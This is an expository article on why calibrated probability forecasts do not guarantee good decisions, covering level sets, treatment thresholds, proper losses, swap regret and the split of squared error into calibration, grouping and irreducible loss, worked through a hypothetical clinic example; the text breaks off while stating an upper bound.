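# Why calibrated forecasts do not by themselves ensure good decisions

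## What is a calibrated forecast, and how does it become a decision?

A weather forecaster is calibrated at 30% if it rains on 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain, and calibrated overall if the same agreement holds at every probability the forecaster uses. People who act on predicted probabilities, such as a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient, can take a calibrated forecast at face value. But they learn much less from calibration about whether the forecast separates the patients who need treatment from those who do not, so a perfectly calibrated forecast can still lead to poor decisions.

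The concept comes from meteorology. The *Monthly Weather Review* published articles on attaching numerical confidence to forecasts in 1906 and 1920. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, published in the same journal, Brier (1950) compared forecast probabilities of rain with observed frequencies and warned that a good match does not by itself show how useful the forecasts are. The US National Weather Service began adding rain probabilities to its public forecasts in 1965, and Murphy and Winkler (1977) found that forecasters could produce such numbers reliably, in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, the statistician Dawid (1982) gave the 30% definition above and studied what forecasters should believe about their own calibration.

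### Predictors, level sets and calibration

Let x be everything on record about a case, and let the outcome y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A predictor is a rule p that assigns each x a probability p(x), called the forecast. The true conditional probability p*(x) is the probability that y = 1 given x. For example, if x holds a patient's age, symptoms and blood count, p*(x) is the share of patients with exactly that record who are sick. A more detailed record would give a different p*(x) for the same patient.

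We observe only outcomes, recorded as ones and zeros, and never p*(x), so we cannot judge a predictor by how far its forecasts are from p*(x). Gopalan and Hu (2025) start from this problem in their survey of the theory, *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, and treat calibration as one way around it. Dawid was more sceptical about p*(x) itself. He doubted that anyone could identify a set of days alike in every relevant respect, or that two forecasters would choose the same set, and he considered it an advantage of calibration that it does not require such a set.

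What calibration does require is a grouping that anyone can carry out. A level set contains all the cases that receive the same forecast. A predictor is calibrated if, for every value v that it uses, the outcome occurs with frequency v in the level set of v:

E[y | p(x) = v] = v

The left-hand side is the average of y over the cases with forecast v. The condition groups cases only by their forecast and constrains only the average of y in each group.

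A predictor might give a 0.3 chance of rain on each of 100 days. The true conditional probability could be 0.3 on every day, or it could be 0.1 on 50 days and 0.5 on the other 50. Both cases would produce about 30 rainy days (5 plus 25 in the second), so the predictor is calibrated at 0.3 in both. Similarly, two groups of patients in a clinic can receive the same forecast even though their risks are quite different.

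Two calibrated predictors can therefore disagree about the same day. Gopalan and Hu point out that one may put the chance of rain at 60% and the other at 30% without contradiction, since each averages over a different group of days. A calibrated forecast of 60% is the frequency of rain across the days the predictor has grouped together, which may differ from the probability of rain given everything known about that day.

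Many predictors satisfy the definition. One extreme is p* itself. Every case in its level set at v has a true conditional probability of exactly v, so the average is v. The other extreme is the base-rate predictor, which ignores x and gives every case the overall frequency of the outcome. Its only level set is the whole population, where the frequency equals the forecast by construction. Many other calibrated predictors lie between these extremes. We can build one by sorting the cases into groups by any feature of x, even a useless one, and forecasting each group's own frequency.

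In an example from *Calibeating*, a paper on improving existing forecasts, it rains on every odd day and never on an even day. One forecaster gives a 100% chance of rain on odd days and 0% on even days, while another gives 50% every day. Both are calibrated over the long run, but only the first helps someone planning a picnic.

The definition extends to more than two outcomes. Suppose a patient has no infection, a viral infection or a bacterial one. A forecast is then a list of probabilities, say (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and a level set contains the cases that receive exactly that list. In the lecture notes *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, Simeone (2026) calls a predictor distribution calibrated if, in every level set, each outcome occurs with its listed frequency. Patients with the list (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) form a separate level set, although their chance of having no infection is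 the same. A predictor that gives each patient the true conditional probabilities is still calibrated, and so is the opposite extreme, which gives every patient the overall frequencies of the three outcomes.

### From a forecast to an action

A forecast does not recommend anything until someone supplies the stakes. The standard way to do so is a utility function u(a, y), a number for how good the result is when the decision-maker takes action a and the outcome is y. If the forecast is q, the expected utility of action a is

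q × u(a, 1) + (1 − q) × u(a, 0)

The best response to a forecast is the action with the highest expected utility if one takes the forecast as true. It is often easier to count losses, which are utilities with the sign reversed, and choose the action with the lowest expected loss. The losses depend on the decision-maker, not on the forecast. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (2025), a study of weather-dependent decisions, points out that they vary from one user to the next, so two people can have different best responses to the same forecast.

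A hypothetical clinic must decide whether to treat each patient for a suspected illness. Treating a healthy patient incurs a loss of 1, for the side effects and the expense. Leaving a sick patient untreated incurs a loss of 4. Treating a sick patient or leaving a healthy one untreated incurs no loss.

| | Patient is sick | Patient is healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Treat | 0 | 1 |
| Do not treat | 4 | 0 |

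With a forecast q that the patient is sick, treatment has an expected cost of 1 − q, because it is wasted only on the healthy. Leaving the patient alone has an expected cost of 4q. At q = 0.1 these come to 0.9 and 0.4, so the clinic should not treat. At q = 0.3 they come to 0.7 and 1.2, and it should. The two are equal where 1 − q = 4q, that is at q = 0.2. Treatment is the best response when the probability of illness is at least 0.2. (At exactly 0.2 either action will do, and the clinic treats.)

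The same steps work for any yes-or-no decision. Let B be the benefit of treating someone who is sick, compared with not treating them, and H the harm of treating someone who is healthy. Treatment is worth it when qB ≥ (1 − q)H, which rearranges to

q ≥ H / (B + H) = 1 / (1 + B/H)

*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) presents this formula as the classic model of Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, who brought the approach into medicine. In the clinic B = 4 and H = 1, so the threshold is 1/5. Only the ratio of B to H matters, so a clinic that multiplied both by ten would treat the same patients. In an everyday example from Gopalan and Hu, the loss is 0.1 for carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 0.9 for getting caught in the rain without one, so the threshold is 0.1.

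One can also use the formula to infer a person's values from their threshold. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, describe a man who would accept a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were at least 20%, but not if it were lower. This implies that he regards a missed cancer as four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy, the same ratio as the clinic's. They suggest that most men's thresholds might lie between 10% and 40%. Few men are likely to have a threshold of 50%, because that would mean they considered an unnecessary biopsy just as bad as a missed cancer.

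When there are more actions to choose from, there are more thresholds. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) considers a doctor who can withhold treatment, order a test first, or treat without testing. It derives two threshold probabilities, one between withholding treatment and testing, and the other between testing and treating without a test.

The derivation assumes that the decision-maker cares about average results. Simeone shows that an agent who wants a utility level it can count on with, say, 95% probability needs a different rule. The derivation also assumes that the utilities stay fixed as the probability changes. Djulbegovic and colleagues argue that this second assumption fails when doctors define a disease by the events that treatment should prevent, as with recurrent blood clots, because the calculation then counts the same harm twice, once in the probability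 and once in the utilities.

A threshold rule also uses only which side of the threshold a forecast falls on. The clinic treats a patient at 0.25 and a patient at 0.95 alike, so a forecast error changes its decision only if it moves the forecast across 0.2. The best response takes q as given. For a calibrated predictor, no other way of turning forecasts into actions does better on average, but the derivation does not establish that q equals p*(x) for a particular patient.

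### Scoring and correcting forecasts

Forecasters need an incentive to report what they believe. Brier's main concern in 1950 was that a badly chosen score would reward them more for "playing the system" than for studying the weather. A proper loss removes that temptation because it is a penalty whose expected value is lowest when the forecaster reports the true probability.

Squared error, (y − p)², is the usual example. If the event has probability q and the forecaster reports p, the expected penalty is

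q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term does not depend on the report, and the first is zero only at p = q, so forecasters do best by reporting the probability they believe. Absolute error, |y − p|, is not proper, although it looks just as reasonable. Its expected value is q + p(1 − 2q), which for q = 0.3 is lowest at p = 0. A forecaster who believed the chance of rain was 30% would therefore get the best expected score by reporting 0%.

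Brier scored ten actual forecasts for ten days, three of which had rain. His score adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", which doubles the figures above. A forecaster who said 0.3 every day would have scored 0.42, one who said 0.2 would have scored 0.44, and one who said 0 would have scored 0.60. The actual forecasts scored 0.19. The constant forecast of 0.3 is the base-rate predictor for those ten days and is perfectly calibrated on them, but its penalty is more than twice that of the actual forecasts, which distinguished between days.

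Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025) note in *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* that any loss becomes proper once the decision-maker takes the action that minimizes expected loss under the forecast. In the clinic, the loss assigned to a forecast is the loss that results from acting on it. When the true probability is 0.3, every report of 0.2 or more leads to treatment and an expected loss of 0.7, and every lower report leads to an expected loss of 1.2. Reporting the true probability is therefore optimal, as the definition requires, but so is reporting any other probability of at least 0.2. Squared error, by contrast, penalizes every departure from the true probability, including those that would not change any treatment decision.

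A forecaster can be honest and still be miscalibrated. The usual remedy is recalibration, which replaces each forecast with the outcome frequency in its level set. In Dawid's example, it rains on only 20% of the days when a forecaster says "30%", so a listener might do best to treat "30%" as "20%". This correction can change decisions. If only 10% of the clinic's patients with a forecast of 0.3 turned out to be sick, recalibration would move all of them from treatment to no treatment. But recalibration cannot separate patients who share a forecast, and it merges level sets that have the same outcome frequency.

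The expected calibration error, or ECE, measures how far a predictor is from being calibrated. It is the average absolute gap between forecast and outcome frequency across level sets, with each level set weighted by its share of the cases:

ECE = E | E[y | p(x)] − p(x) |

Suppose a forecaster gives a 0.3 probability of rain on 400 days, of which 80 are rainy, and 0.6 on 600 days, of which 360 are rainy. The forecast differs from the observed frequency by 0.1 in the first group and by zero in the second, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.04. Recalibrating the 0.3 forecasts to 0.2 would bring the ECE to zero.

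Real predictors rarely repeat a forecast exactly, so a level set may contain only one case, too few to give a useful frequency. Practitioners therefore group similar forecasts into bins and compare the average forecast in each bin with the observed frequency. When there are several possible outcomes, they usually check only the probability of the most likely one, which is a much weaker test than distribution calibration. Simeone warns that the result depends on the number and width of the bins, which are arbitrary. Wide bins can hide errors that cancel out, and narrow bins contain too few cases to distinguish miscalibration from chance.

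## What does calibration guarantee to someone who acts on the forecast?

Calibration gives two guarantees to anyone who bases decisions on the forecasts, which Gopalan and colleagues call "no surprises" and "no regrets". No surprises means that the loss a decision-maker computes from the forecasts equals, on average, the loss they incur. No regrets means that no other rule for turning the forecasts into actions has a lower average loss than always choosing the action with the lowest expected loss according to the forecast. Both guarantees hold for every loss function, so the designer of a predictor does not need to know who will use it or what losses they face.

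Suppose a calibrated predictor gives 100 of the clinic's patients a forecast of 0.3 and another 100 a forecast of 0.1. On average, 30 patients in the first group and 10 in the second are sick. The clinic's best response is to treat the first group and not the second. The forecasts imply an expected loss of 0.7 per patient in the first group and 0.4 in the second, or 110 in total. On average, the clinic treats 70 healthy patients, at a loss of 70, and leaves 10 sick patients untreated, at a loss of 40, so its actual loss also averages 110.

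Only four rules are available to a clinic that sees nothing but these two forecasts:

| Rule | Loss at forecast 0.3 | Loss at forecast 0.1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat only at 0.3 (best response) | 70 | 40 | 110 |
| Treat everyone | 70 | 90 | 160 |
| Treat no one | 120 | 40 | 160 |
| Treat only at 0.1 | 120 | 90 | 210 |

These figures are averages. In one group of 100 patients with a forecast of 0.3, finding 25 or 35 who are sick would not be unusual.

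### Why the guarantees hold

Gopalan and Hu prove the no-regrets guarantee by working within one level set at a time, and the same calculation yields no surprises. Take all the cases with forecast v. A rule that sees only the forecast cannot tell these cases apart, so it takes a single action a in all of them. The utility is u(a, 1) where the event happens and u(a, 0) where it does not. If the predictor is calibrated, the event happens in a fraction v of the cases, so the average utility is

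E[u(a, y) | p(x) = v] = v × u(a, 1) + (1 − v) × u(a, 0)

The right-hand side is the expected utility that the decision-maker computes from the forecast, so the equation proves the no-surprises guarantee. The equation holds for bad actions as well as good ones, so a clinic that treated no one could still predict its loss of 160.

By definition, the best response is the action that maximizes the right-hand side. So no other action has a higher average utility in this level set, and the same holds in every other level set. The overall average is the average across level sets, weighted by their size, so no other rule can beat the best response overall. Choosing at random does not help either, because it only mixes the average utilities of the actions involved. Simeone gives the same proof for several outcomes, where the predictor must be distribution calibrated.

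The proof uses calibration only once, to replace the outcome frequency in the level set with v. If the predictor is miscalibrated, the best action in a level set is the best response to the actual frequency, which is the recalibrated forecast. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) gives the example of a predictor that forecasts a 0.4 chance of rain on half of the days and 0.6 on the other half, when it actually rains on 20% of the first group and 80% of the second. People who watched for long enough would learn to read 0.4 as 0.2 and 0.6 as 0.8, and would then decide as well as if the forecasts had been recalibrated. So calibration adds no information to a forecast, but it saves users from having to learn the actual frequency behind each number.

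Researchers often summarize the two guarantees by saying that one can trust a calibrated predictor as if it were "Bayes optimal", as *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (2026) does. The Bayes optimal predictor is p*. The phrase means that the best response is the right strategy, and that losses are what they would be if the forecasts were the true conditional probabilities. Losses can still be higher than they would be with p*. For example, the base-rate predictor would give all 200 of the clinic's patients a forecast of 0.2. The clinic would treat everyone and lose 160, as it expected. Both guarantees would hold, although the clinic loses only 110 with the predictor that separates the two groups.

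### Why only calibrated predictors offer them to everyone

A single decision-maker may need much less than calibration. Hu and Wu's miscalibrated predictor is good enough for someone who takes an umbrella when the chance of rain is at least 0.5, since moving 0.4 to 0.2 and 0.6 to 0.8 changes none of their decisions. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* gives a condition for a doctor who treats patients above a fixed risk threshold. Provided that illness becomes more frequent as the score rises, recalibrating the score cannot improve treatment decisions if and only if the score is already calibrated at the threshold.

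If the best response is optimal in every decision problem, however, the predictor must be calibrated. Gopalan and Hu show this with one problem, in which the action is a number a between 0 and 1 and the utility is 1 − (a − y)². Squared error is a proper loss, so the best response to a forecast v is to choose a = v. Let r be the actual outcome frequency in that level set. The average utility of choosing a is then

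1 − (a − r)² − r(1 − r)

This is highest at a = r, and choosing v instead lowers it by (v − r)². On average, the best response therefore falls short of the best rule by the mean squared gap between forecast and frequency. If the shortfall is zero, every forecast that has positive probability equals the frequency in its level set, so the predictor is calibrated. For Hu and Wu's predictor, both gaps are 0.2 and the shortfall is 0.04.

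Miscalibration can also cause losses in ordinary yes-or-no decisions, if the threshold for acting falls between the forecast and the frequency. Suppose someone loses 0.3 by preparing for rain on a dry day and 0.7 by failing to prepare on a wet one, so they do better to prepare when the probability of rain is above 0.3. When Hu and Wu's predictor gives 0.4, this person prepares. Since it rains on only 20% of those days, their average loss is 0.24 a day, compared with 0.14 if they had not prepared. Whenever the forecast differs from the frequency, some threshold lies between them, so a designer who does not know the users' thresholds cannot assume that an error is harmless.

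### Calibration as the absence of swap regret

Another way to express the no-regrets guarantee is to look at the decision-maker's past actions instead of the forecasts. External regret is what someone could have gained by taking the same fixed action every time. Swap regret is the most that they could have gained by consistently replacing each action with another. For actions a₁, …, a_T and outcomes y₁, …, y_T,

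swap regret = max over σ of (1/T) Σ [u(σ(a_t), y_t) − u(a_t, y_t)]

where σ assigns a replacement to each action, possibly the same action. As *Near-optimal Swap Regret Minimization for Convex Losses* (2026) emphasizes, ruling out swap regret is a much stronger guarantee than ruling out external regret.

The difference appears once there are three actions. Suppose the clinic can also use a test that adds a loss of 0.5 per patient and identifies the sick with certainty, so that it treats only them. The best response is now to do nothing below a forecast of 0.125, treat above 0.5 and test in between. Suppose also that the predictor gives forecasts of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9 to three groups of 100 patients, whose actual frequencies of illness are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.9. The clinic loses 40 on the first group, 50 on the second and 10 on the third, or 100 in total. It would have lost 130 by treating everyone,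 150 by testing everyone and 680 by doing nothing, so no fixed action would have been better. But it would have lost only 30 on the second group, instead of 50, if it had treated all those patients rather than testing them. The clinic's swap regret is therefore 20, or about 0.07 per patient, and it is caused by the miscalibrated forecast of 0.4.

A predictor is calibrated if and only if everyone who best responds to it has zero swap regret, whatever their actions and utilities. Calibration implies zero swap regret by the proof above, because the forecast determines the action and the action determines its replacement, so any swap is a rule that uses only the forecast. The converse follows from the squared-error problem, where each forecast leads to a different action, so swapping actions amounts to changing the response to each forecast.

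In other problems, two forecasts can lead to the same action, and Hu and Wu point out that a swap must then change both decisions or neither. If the clinic treats at forecasts of both 0.3 and 0.9, no swap can stop treatment at 0.3 alone. Zero swap regret in a single decision problem is therefore weaker than the no-regrets guarantee for that problem, although the two conditions are equivalent when required for every problem.

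Hu and Wu credit the characterization to the statistician Dean Foster and the economist Rakesh Vohra, whose *Regret in the On-Line Decision Problem* (1999) surveys decisions made without any knowledge of what will happen. Their earlier paper, *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium* (1997), had already made the central argument in game theory. It studies two players who meet repeatedly, each forecasting the other's move and choosing the best response to that forecast. If both players' forecasts are calibrated, the long-run pattern of play approaches the set of correlated equilibria, in which neither player could gain by consistently replacing one move with another.

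The proof relies on averaging. If a move is the best response to each of several forecasts, it is also the best response to any average of them. On the rounds in which a player makes that move, the opponent's actual frequencies equal the average of the player's calibrated forecasts, so the move is the best response to those frequencies. Likewise, if the clinic treats patients whose forecasts are 0.3 and 0.9, the share of sick patients among all those treated lies between these values, and so above the threshold of 0.2.

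The argument requires the decision-maker to break ties between actions by a rule that depends only on the forecast, as the clinic does by always treating at 0.2. Foster and Vohra illustrate why with the game of matching pennies, in which the first player wins if the two coins match and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players forecast a 50% chance of heads in every round, and both break the tie by showing heads in even rounds and tails in odd ones. Both forecasts are calibrated and every move is a best response, yet the coins always match and the second player loses every round. That player would have won every round by swapping heads and tails. The proof fails here because the second player takes different actions in rounds with the same forecast.

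### What the best response is compared with

The no-regrets guarantee covers only rules that see the forecast and nothing else. Even a second calibrated forecast can make better decisions possible. Imagine 400 days on which two forecasters give the following chances of rain:

| First forecaster | Second forecaster | Days | Rainy days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 100 | 100 |
| 60% | 30% | 100 | 20 |
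| 30% | 60% | 100 | 20 |
| 30% | 30% | 100 | 40 |

The first forecaster says 60% on 200 days, of which 120 are rainy, and 30% on the other 200, of which 60 are rainy. The second forecaster has the same totals, so both are calibrated. On 100 of the days, the first says 60% and the second says 30%. Both can be calibrated despite this disagreement because each figure is an average over a different set of 200 days. On those 100 days, it rains only 20% of the time, less than either forecast.

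Someone who should prepare whenever rain is more likely than not would be right on 260 days by following either forecaster alone. If they prepared only when both forecasters said 60%, they would be right on 320. *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (2026) makes the general point that a rule using several calibrated forecasts can outperform every rule using just one.

But knowing that the forecasts are calibrated may not be enough to find such a rule. With the same forecasts on the same days, it could have rained on anywhere from 20% to 60% of the days when the first forecaster said 60% and the second said 30%, and both would still be calibrated. *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* therefore studies the highest payoff that a decision-maker can guarantee from calibration alone.

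*Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) describes a stricter test, Feinberg and Stewart's cross-calibration test, which checks whether each forecaster remains calibrated given the others' forecasts. Both forecasters in the table would fail it.

The guarantee also concerns averages, not individual cases. Some of the patients with a forecast of 0.3 may have a true conditional probability of 0.1, which makes treatment the wrong choice for them. According to *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none*, a calibrated risk model does at least as well overall as treating everyone or treating no one, but it can do worse than one of these policies within a subgroup. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) notes that calibration predicts how often a given utility will occur but generally not when. The clinic can expect 70 unnecessary treatments among the 100 patients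 with a forecast of 0.3, but it cannot tell in advance which patients will receive them.

### The assumptions

The proof, like the threshold rule, assumes that the decision-maker wants the highest expected utility. Calibrated forecasts still help a more cautious decision-maker, because they correctly predict how often each level of utility will occur under any rule that uses only the forecast.

The utilities must depend only on the action and the outcome. Suppose side effects are three times as harmful to frail patients as to others. Two level sets might each contain 30% sick patients, but treatment would do more harm in the one where more of the healthy patients were frail. The outcome frequency would no longer determine the average loss. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* therefore requires calibration within sets of cases that have the same utilities, which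 here means checking calibration separately for frail patients.

The guarantee also depends on the decision-maker having no relevant information besides the forecast. A doctor who can see that a patient is getting worse may do better by departing from the best response to the forecast.

The frequencies that made the predictor calibrated must still hold in the population where people use it. Past records can support this assumption but cannot prove it. *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none* cautions that doctors can rarely establish calibration from data, and that a policy's advantage among observed patients may differ from its expected advantage.

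Finally, the action must not affect the outcome. The clinic meets this condition because its forecast is about whether a patient is already sick, which treatment cannot change. If the clinic instead forecast whether the patient would be in hospital a month later, treatment could change the frequency that the calculation relies on.

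## Why can a perfectly calibrated forecast still lead to poor decisions?

A calibrated forecast leads to poor decisions when it gives the same number to cases that call for different actions. Suppose the clinic has 1,000 patients, and its predictor gives each of them a 30% chance of being sick, but the true conditional probability is 10% for 500 of them and 50% for the other 500. On average, 50 patients in the first group and 250 in the second are sick, for a total of 300 out of 1,000, so the predictor is perfectly calibrated.

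The clinic's threshold is 20%, so it treats everyone. Its losses under each policy are as follows:

| | Loss if treated | Loss if not treated |
|---|---|---|
| 500 patients with a 10% risk | 450 | 200 |
| 500 patients with a 50% risk | 250 | 1,000 |
| All 1,000 patients | 700 | 1,200 |

Treating everyone gives a loss of 700, because 700 patients are healthy. Acting on the true conditional probabilities would mean treating only the second group, for a loss of 200 + 250 = 450. The clinic therefore loses an extra 250, or 0.25 per patient.

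Both guarantees of calibration still hold, since the clinic expected to lose 700 and no rule based on the forecast alone loses less. To reduce its loss to 450, the clinic would need information from the patients' records that separates the two groups, such as a blood count.

The same forecast does no harm to a clinic with different stakes. Suppose a second clinic uses a harsher drug and loses 3 by treating a healthy patient and 2 by leaving a sick one untreated. Its threshold for treatment is 3/5, or 60%, so it treats no one and loses 600. Knowing the true conditional probabilities would not change its decision or its loss, because 10% and 50% are both below the threshold.

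High accuracy does not rule out the problem either. If we classify each patient by the more likely outcome, the 30% forecast labels everyone healthy and is right about 700 patients. The true conditional probabilities would also give 700 correct labels, 450 in the first group and 250 in the second. So the predictor is perfectly calibrated and as accurate as possible, but it still costs the first clinic 250. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, make the same point with a predictor whose forecasts are always on the same side of 50% as the true conditional probabilities, but can otherwise be far from them. They found confusion between calibrated forecasts and true conditional probabilities even in well-regarded works, sometimes because of incorrect plain-English definitions of calibration.

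A miscalibrated predictor can even lead to better decisions than a calibrated one. Suppose another predictor gives the first group a 0% chance of being sick and the second group 60%, so every forecast is wrong by 10 percentage points. The clinic now treats only the second group and loses 450, compared with 700 under the calibrated predictor. The clinic will lose more than it expects, because the new forecasts imply a loss of only 200, whereas the calibrated forecasts correctly implied a loss of 700.

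### Three sources of squared error

Squared error does distinguish these predictors. If each patient's forecast were the true conditional probability, the expected squared error would be 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 in the first group and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in the second, or 0.17 on average. A forecast of 0.3 for everyone gives an expected squared error of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21.

The meteorologist Allan Murphy published a formula in 1973 that explains such differences. Let b be the overall frequency of the outcome and r the frequency in a case's level set. Then

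expected squared error = b(1 − b) − E[(r − b)²] + E[(p − r)²]

The first term, uncertainty, is the squared error of the base-rate predictor. The second, resolution, measures how much the outcome frequency varies between level sets, and it reduces the error. The third, reliability, is the mean squared gap between forecast and frequency, so despite its name it is zero for a calibrated predictor. The formula gives 0.21 − 0 + 0 = 0.21 for the clinic's constant forecast and 0.21 − 0.04 + 0 = 0.17 for the true conditional probabilities. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) extended the formula to all strictly proper losses and any finite number of outcomes.

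Murphy's formula takes the base-rate predictor as its starting point. To find out how much room for improvement is left, it is more useful to start from the true conditional probabilities, as Kull and Flach (2015), in *Novel Decompositions of Proper Scoring Rules for Classification*, do:

expected squared error = E[(p − r)²] + E[(r − p*)²] + E[p*(1 − p*)]

The formula comes from splitting the expected squared error twice. Within a level set, where every case has the same forecast p, the outcome occurs with frequency r, so the expected squared error is (p − r)² + r(1 − r). The first term is the calibration loss, and the second is the variance of the outcomes. Part of that variance arises because the cases have different true conditional probabilities, and this part is the grouping loss. The rest is the irreducible loss, which arises because each case's outcome is uncertain even given its full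 record. In the clinic, the variance of 0.21 is the sum of a grouping loss of 0.04 and an irreducible loss of 0.17.

Grouping loss is therefore the variance of the true conditional probabilities within a level set, averaged over the level sets. The clinic's two groups each lie 0.2 from their mean of 0.3, so the variance is 0.2² = 0.04. Four possible predictors for the clinic compare as follows:

| Forecasts for the two groups | Calibration loss | Grouping loss | Irreducible loss | Squared error | Clinic's total loss |
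|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 450 |
| 0% and 60% | 0.01 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 450 |
| 30% and 30% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 700 |
| 40% and 40% | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 700 |

Recalibration would turn the last predictor into the one above it, which lowers the squared error by 0.01 and changes no decisions. Kull and Flach give a similar example, in which two models divide eight cases into the same two groups of four. The actual frequencies in the groups are 0.75 and 0.5. One model forecasts 0.9 and 0.3, and the other forecasts 0.9 and 0.4, so the second has about half the calibration loss of the first. Because the groups are the same, the models have equal grouping losses, and recalibration would make them identical.

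*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) explains that each kind of loss needs a different remedy. Recalibration can reduce only the calibration loss. Reducing the grouping loss requires a predictor that preserves more of the information in x, and reducing the irreducible loss requires adding information to x. Suppose a new test divided the clinic's 500 patients with a 50% risk into 250 with a 10% risk and 250 with a 90% risk. The irreducible loss would fall from 0.17 to 0.09. The clinic would treat only the patients with a 90% risk, and its total loss would fall from 450 to 325.

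The squared error alone does not show which remedy is needed. If each of the 1,000 patients had a true conditional probability of 30%, the constant forecast would also have a squared error of 0.21, but all of it would be irreducible. The forecasts and outcomes would look the same as in the clinic with two kinds of patient. According to Gopalan and Hu, a large squared error may mean either that outcomes are inherently random or that they follow a pattern too complex for the predictors under consideration. Telling these apart requires the patients' records as well as their forecasts and outcomes.

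### Why some grouping costs nothing

The grouping loss is 0.04 for both clinics, although only the first makes worse decisions because of it. To see why, let V(q) be the expected utility of the best response to a forecast q:

V(q) = max over a of [q × u(a, 1) + (1 − q) × u(a, 0)]

By the no-surprises guarantee, someone who acts on a calibrated predictor receives an average payoff of

E[V(p(x))]

Each action's expected utility is a straight line in q. V follows whichever line is highest, so its slope never decreases as q rises, which makes V convex. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function over several values is at least the function's value at their mean. Merging calibrated forecasts of 0.1 and 0.5 into one forecast of 0.3 therefore can't raise the average payoff, whatever the decision. Bröcker proves the corresponding result for proper losses, where the expected loss of a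 calibrated forecast is the average of a concave function.

Whether the merger lowers the payoff depends on whether V bends between the merged values. Expressed as a loss, the first clinic's curve is the smaller of 1 − q and 4q. It equals 0.4 at q = 0.1 and 0.5 at q = 0.5, which average 0.45, but it equals 0.7 at q = 0.3, so the grouping raises the average loss by 0.25. The second clinic's curve is the smaller of 3(1 − q) and 2q. It equals 0.2 at q = 0.1 and 1.0 at q = 0.5, which average 0.6, the same as its value at q = 0.3. The grouping doesn't change the average loss here because the curve bends only at the threshold of 0.6 and is straight from 0.1 to 0.5.

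For squared error the curve is q(1 − q), which bends everywhere, so grouping adds to the error unless the cases have equal true conditional probabilities. The same is true of log loss, which penalizes a forecast by minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado show that the grouping term for log loss is the information x contains about the outcome beyond what the forecast conveys. For the clinic this is about 0.15 bits per patient. A positive grouping term shows that the forecast omits information in x, but not whether anyone's decision depends on that information.

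### Regret from miscalibration and regret from grouping

Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, apply the same division directly to decisions between two actions. They start from the total regret, the utility lost by acting on the forecasts instead of the true conditional probabilities, and split it in two:

total regret = calibration regret + grouping regret

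Calibration regret is the extra loss from taking the forecast at face value instead of following the best rule that uses only the forecast, which is to recalibrate it and then choose the best action. It depends on how far the outcome frequency is from the decision threshold at the forecast values where recalibration would change the action. Grouping regret is the loss that remains under that best rule compared with acting on the true conditional probabilities, and neither regret can be negative.

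Suppose the clinic's predictor gave everyone a 15% chance of being sick. The clinic would treat no one and lose 1,200. After recalibration to 30%, it would treat everyone and lose 700. With the true conditional probabilities, it would lose 450. The total regret is 750, with 500 from miscalibration and 250 from grouping. Perez-Lebel and colleagues point out that much of the research on forecasts and decisions considers only the regret from miscalibration. Grouping can still cause substantial regret when there is none from miscalibration.

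The grouping regret in a level set can be calculated exactly. Let t be the threshold, and let B and H be the benefit of treating a sick patient and the harm of treating a healthy one, as before. The clinic chooses the wrong action for a patient only when the patient's true conditional probability, p*, and the outcome frequency, r, are on opposite sides of t. Each such patient adds (B + H) × |p* − t| to the regret. In the clinic example, B + H = 5 and half the patients are on the wrong side, each 0.1 below the threshold, so the regret is 5 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.25 per patient.

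This formula requires knowing how the true conditional probabilities are distributed, whereas the grouping loss gives only their variance. Very different regrets are possible with the same variance. In each of these populations, the average risk is 30%, the variance is 0.04, and treating everyone costs 700:

| Patients | Loss with the true conditional probabilities | Grouping regret per patient |
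|---|---|---|
| 800 at 20%, 200 at 70% | 700 | 0 |
| 500 at 10%, 500 at 50% | 450 | 0.25 |
| 308 at 0%, 692 at 43% | 392 | 0.31 |

In the first population no one is below the threshold, so treating everyone is already the best policy. In the third, the clinic treats 308 patients who have no chance of being sick. Perez-Lebel and colleagues therefore derive a lower and an upper bound, which are the limits of what can be concluded from the frequency r, the threshold t and the variance G of the true conditional probabilities in the level set.

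The lower bound is

(B + H) × max(0, G − M)

where M = (1 − r)(r − t) if r is at least t, and M = r(t − r) if it is less. M is the largest variance that is possible without any regret. In the clinic, regret is zero if every patient's risk is at least 20%. The way to spread the risks as widely as possible under that condition, while keeping the average at 30%, is to have 875 patients at exactly 20% and 125 who are certain to be sick. This gives a variance of 0.07. Any greater variance would mean that some patients were below the threshold, and that treating them was a mistake. The clinic's actual variance is only 0.04, so the lower bound is zero.

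The upper bound is

½ × (B + H) × (√(G + (r − t)²) − |r − t|)

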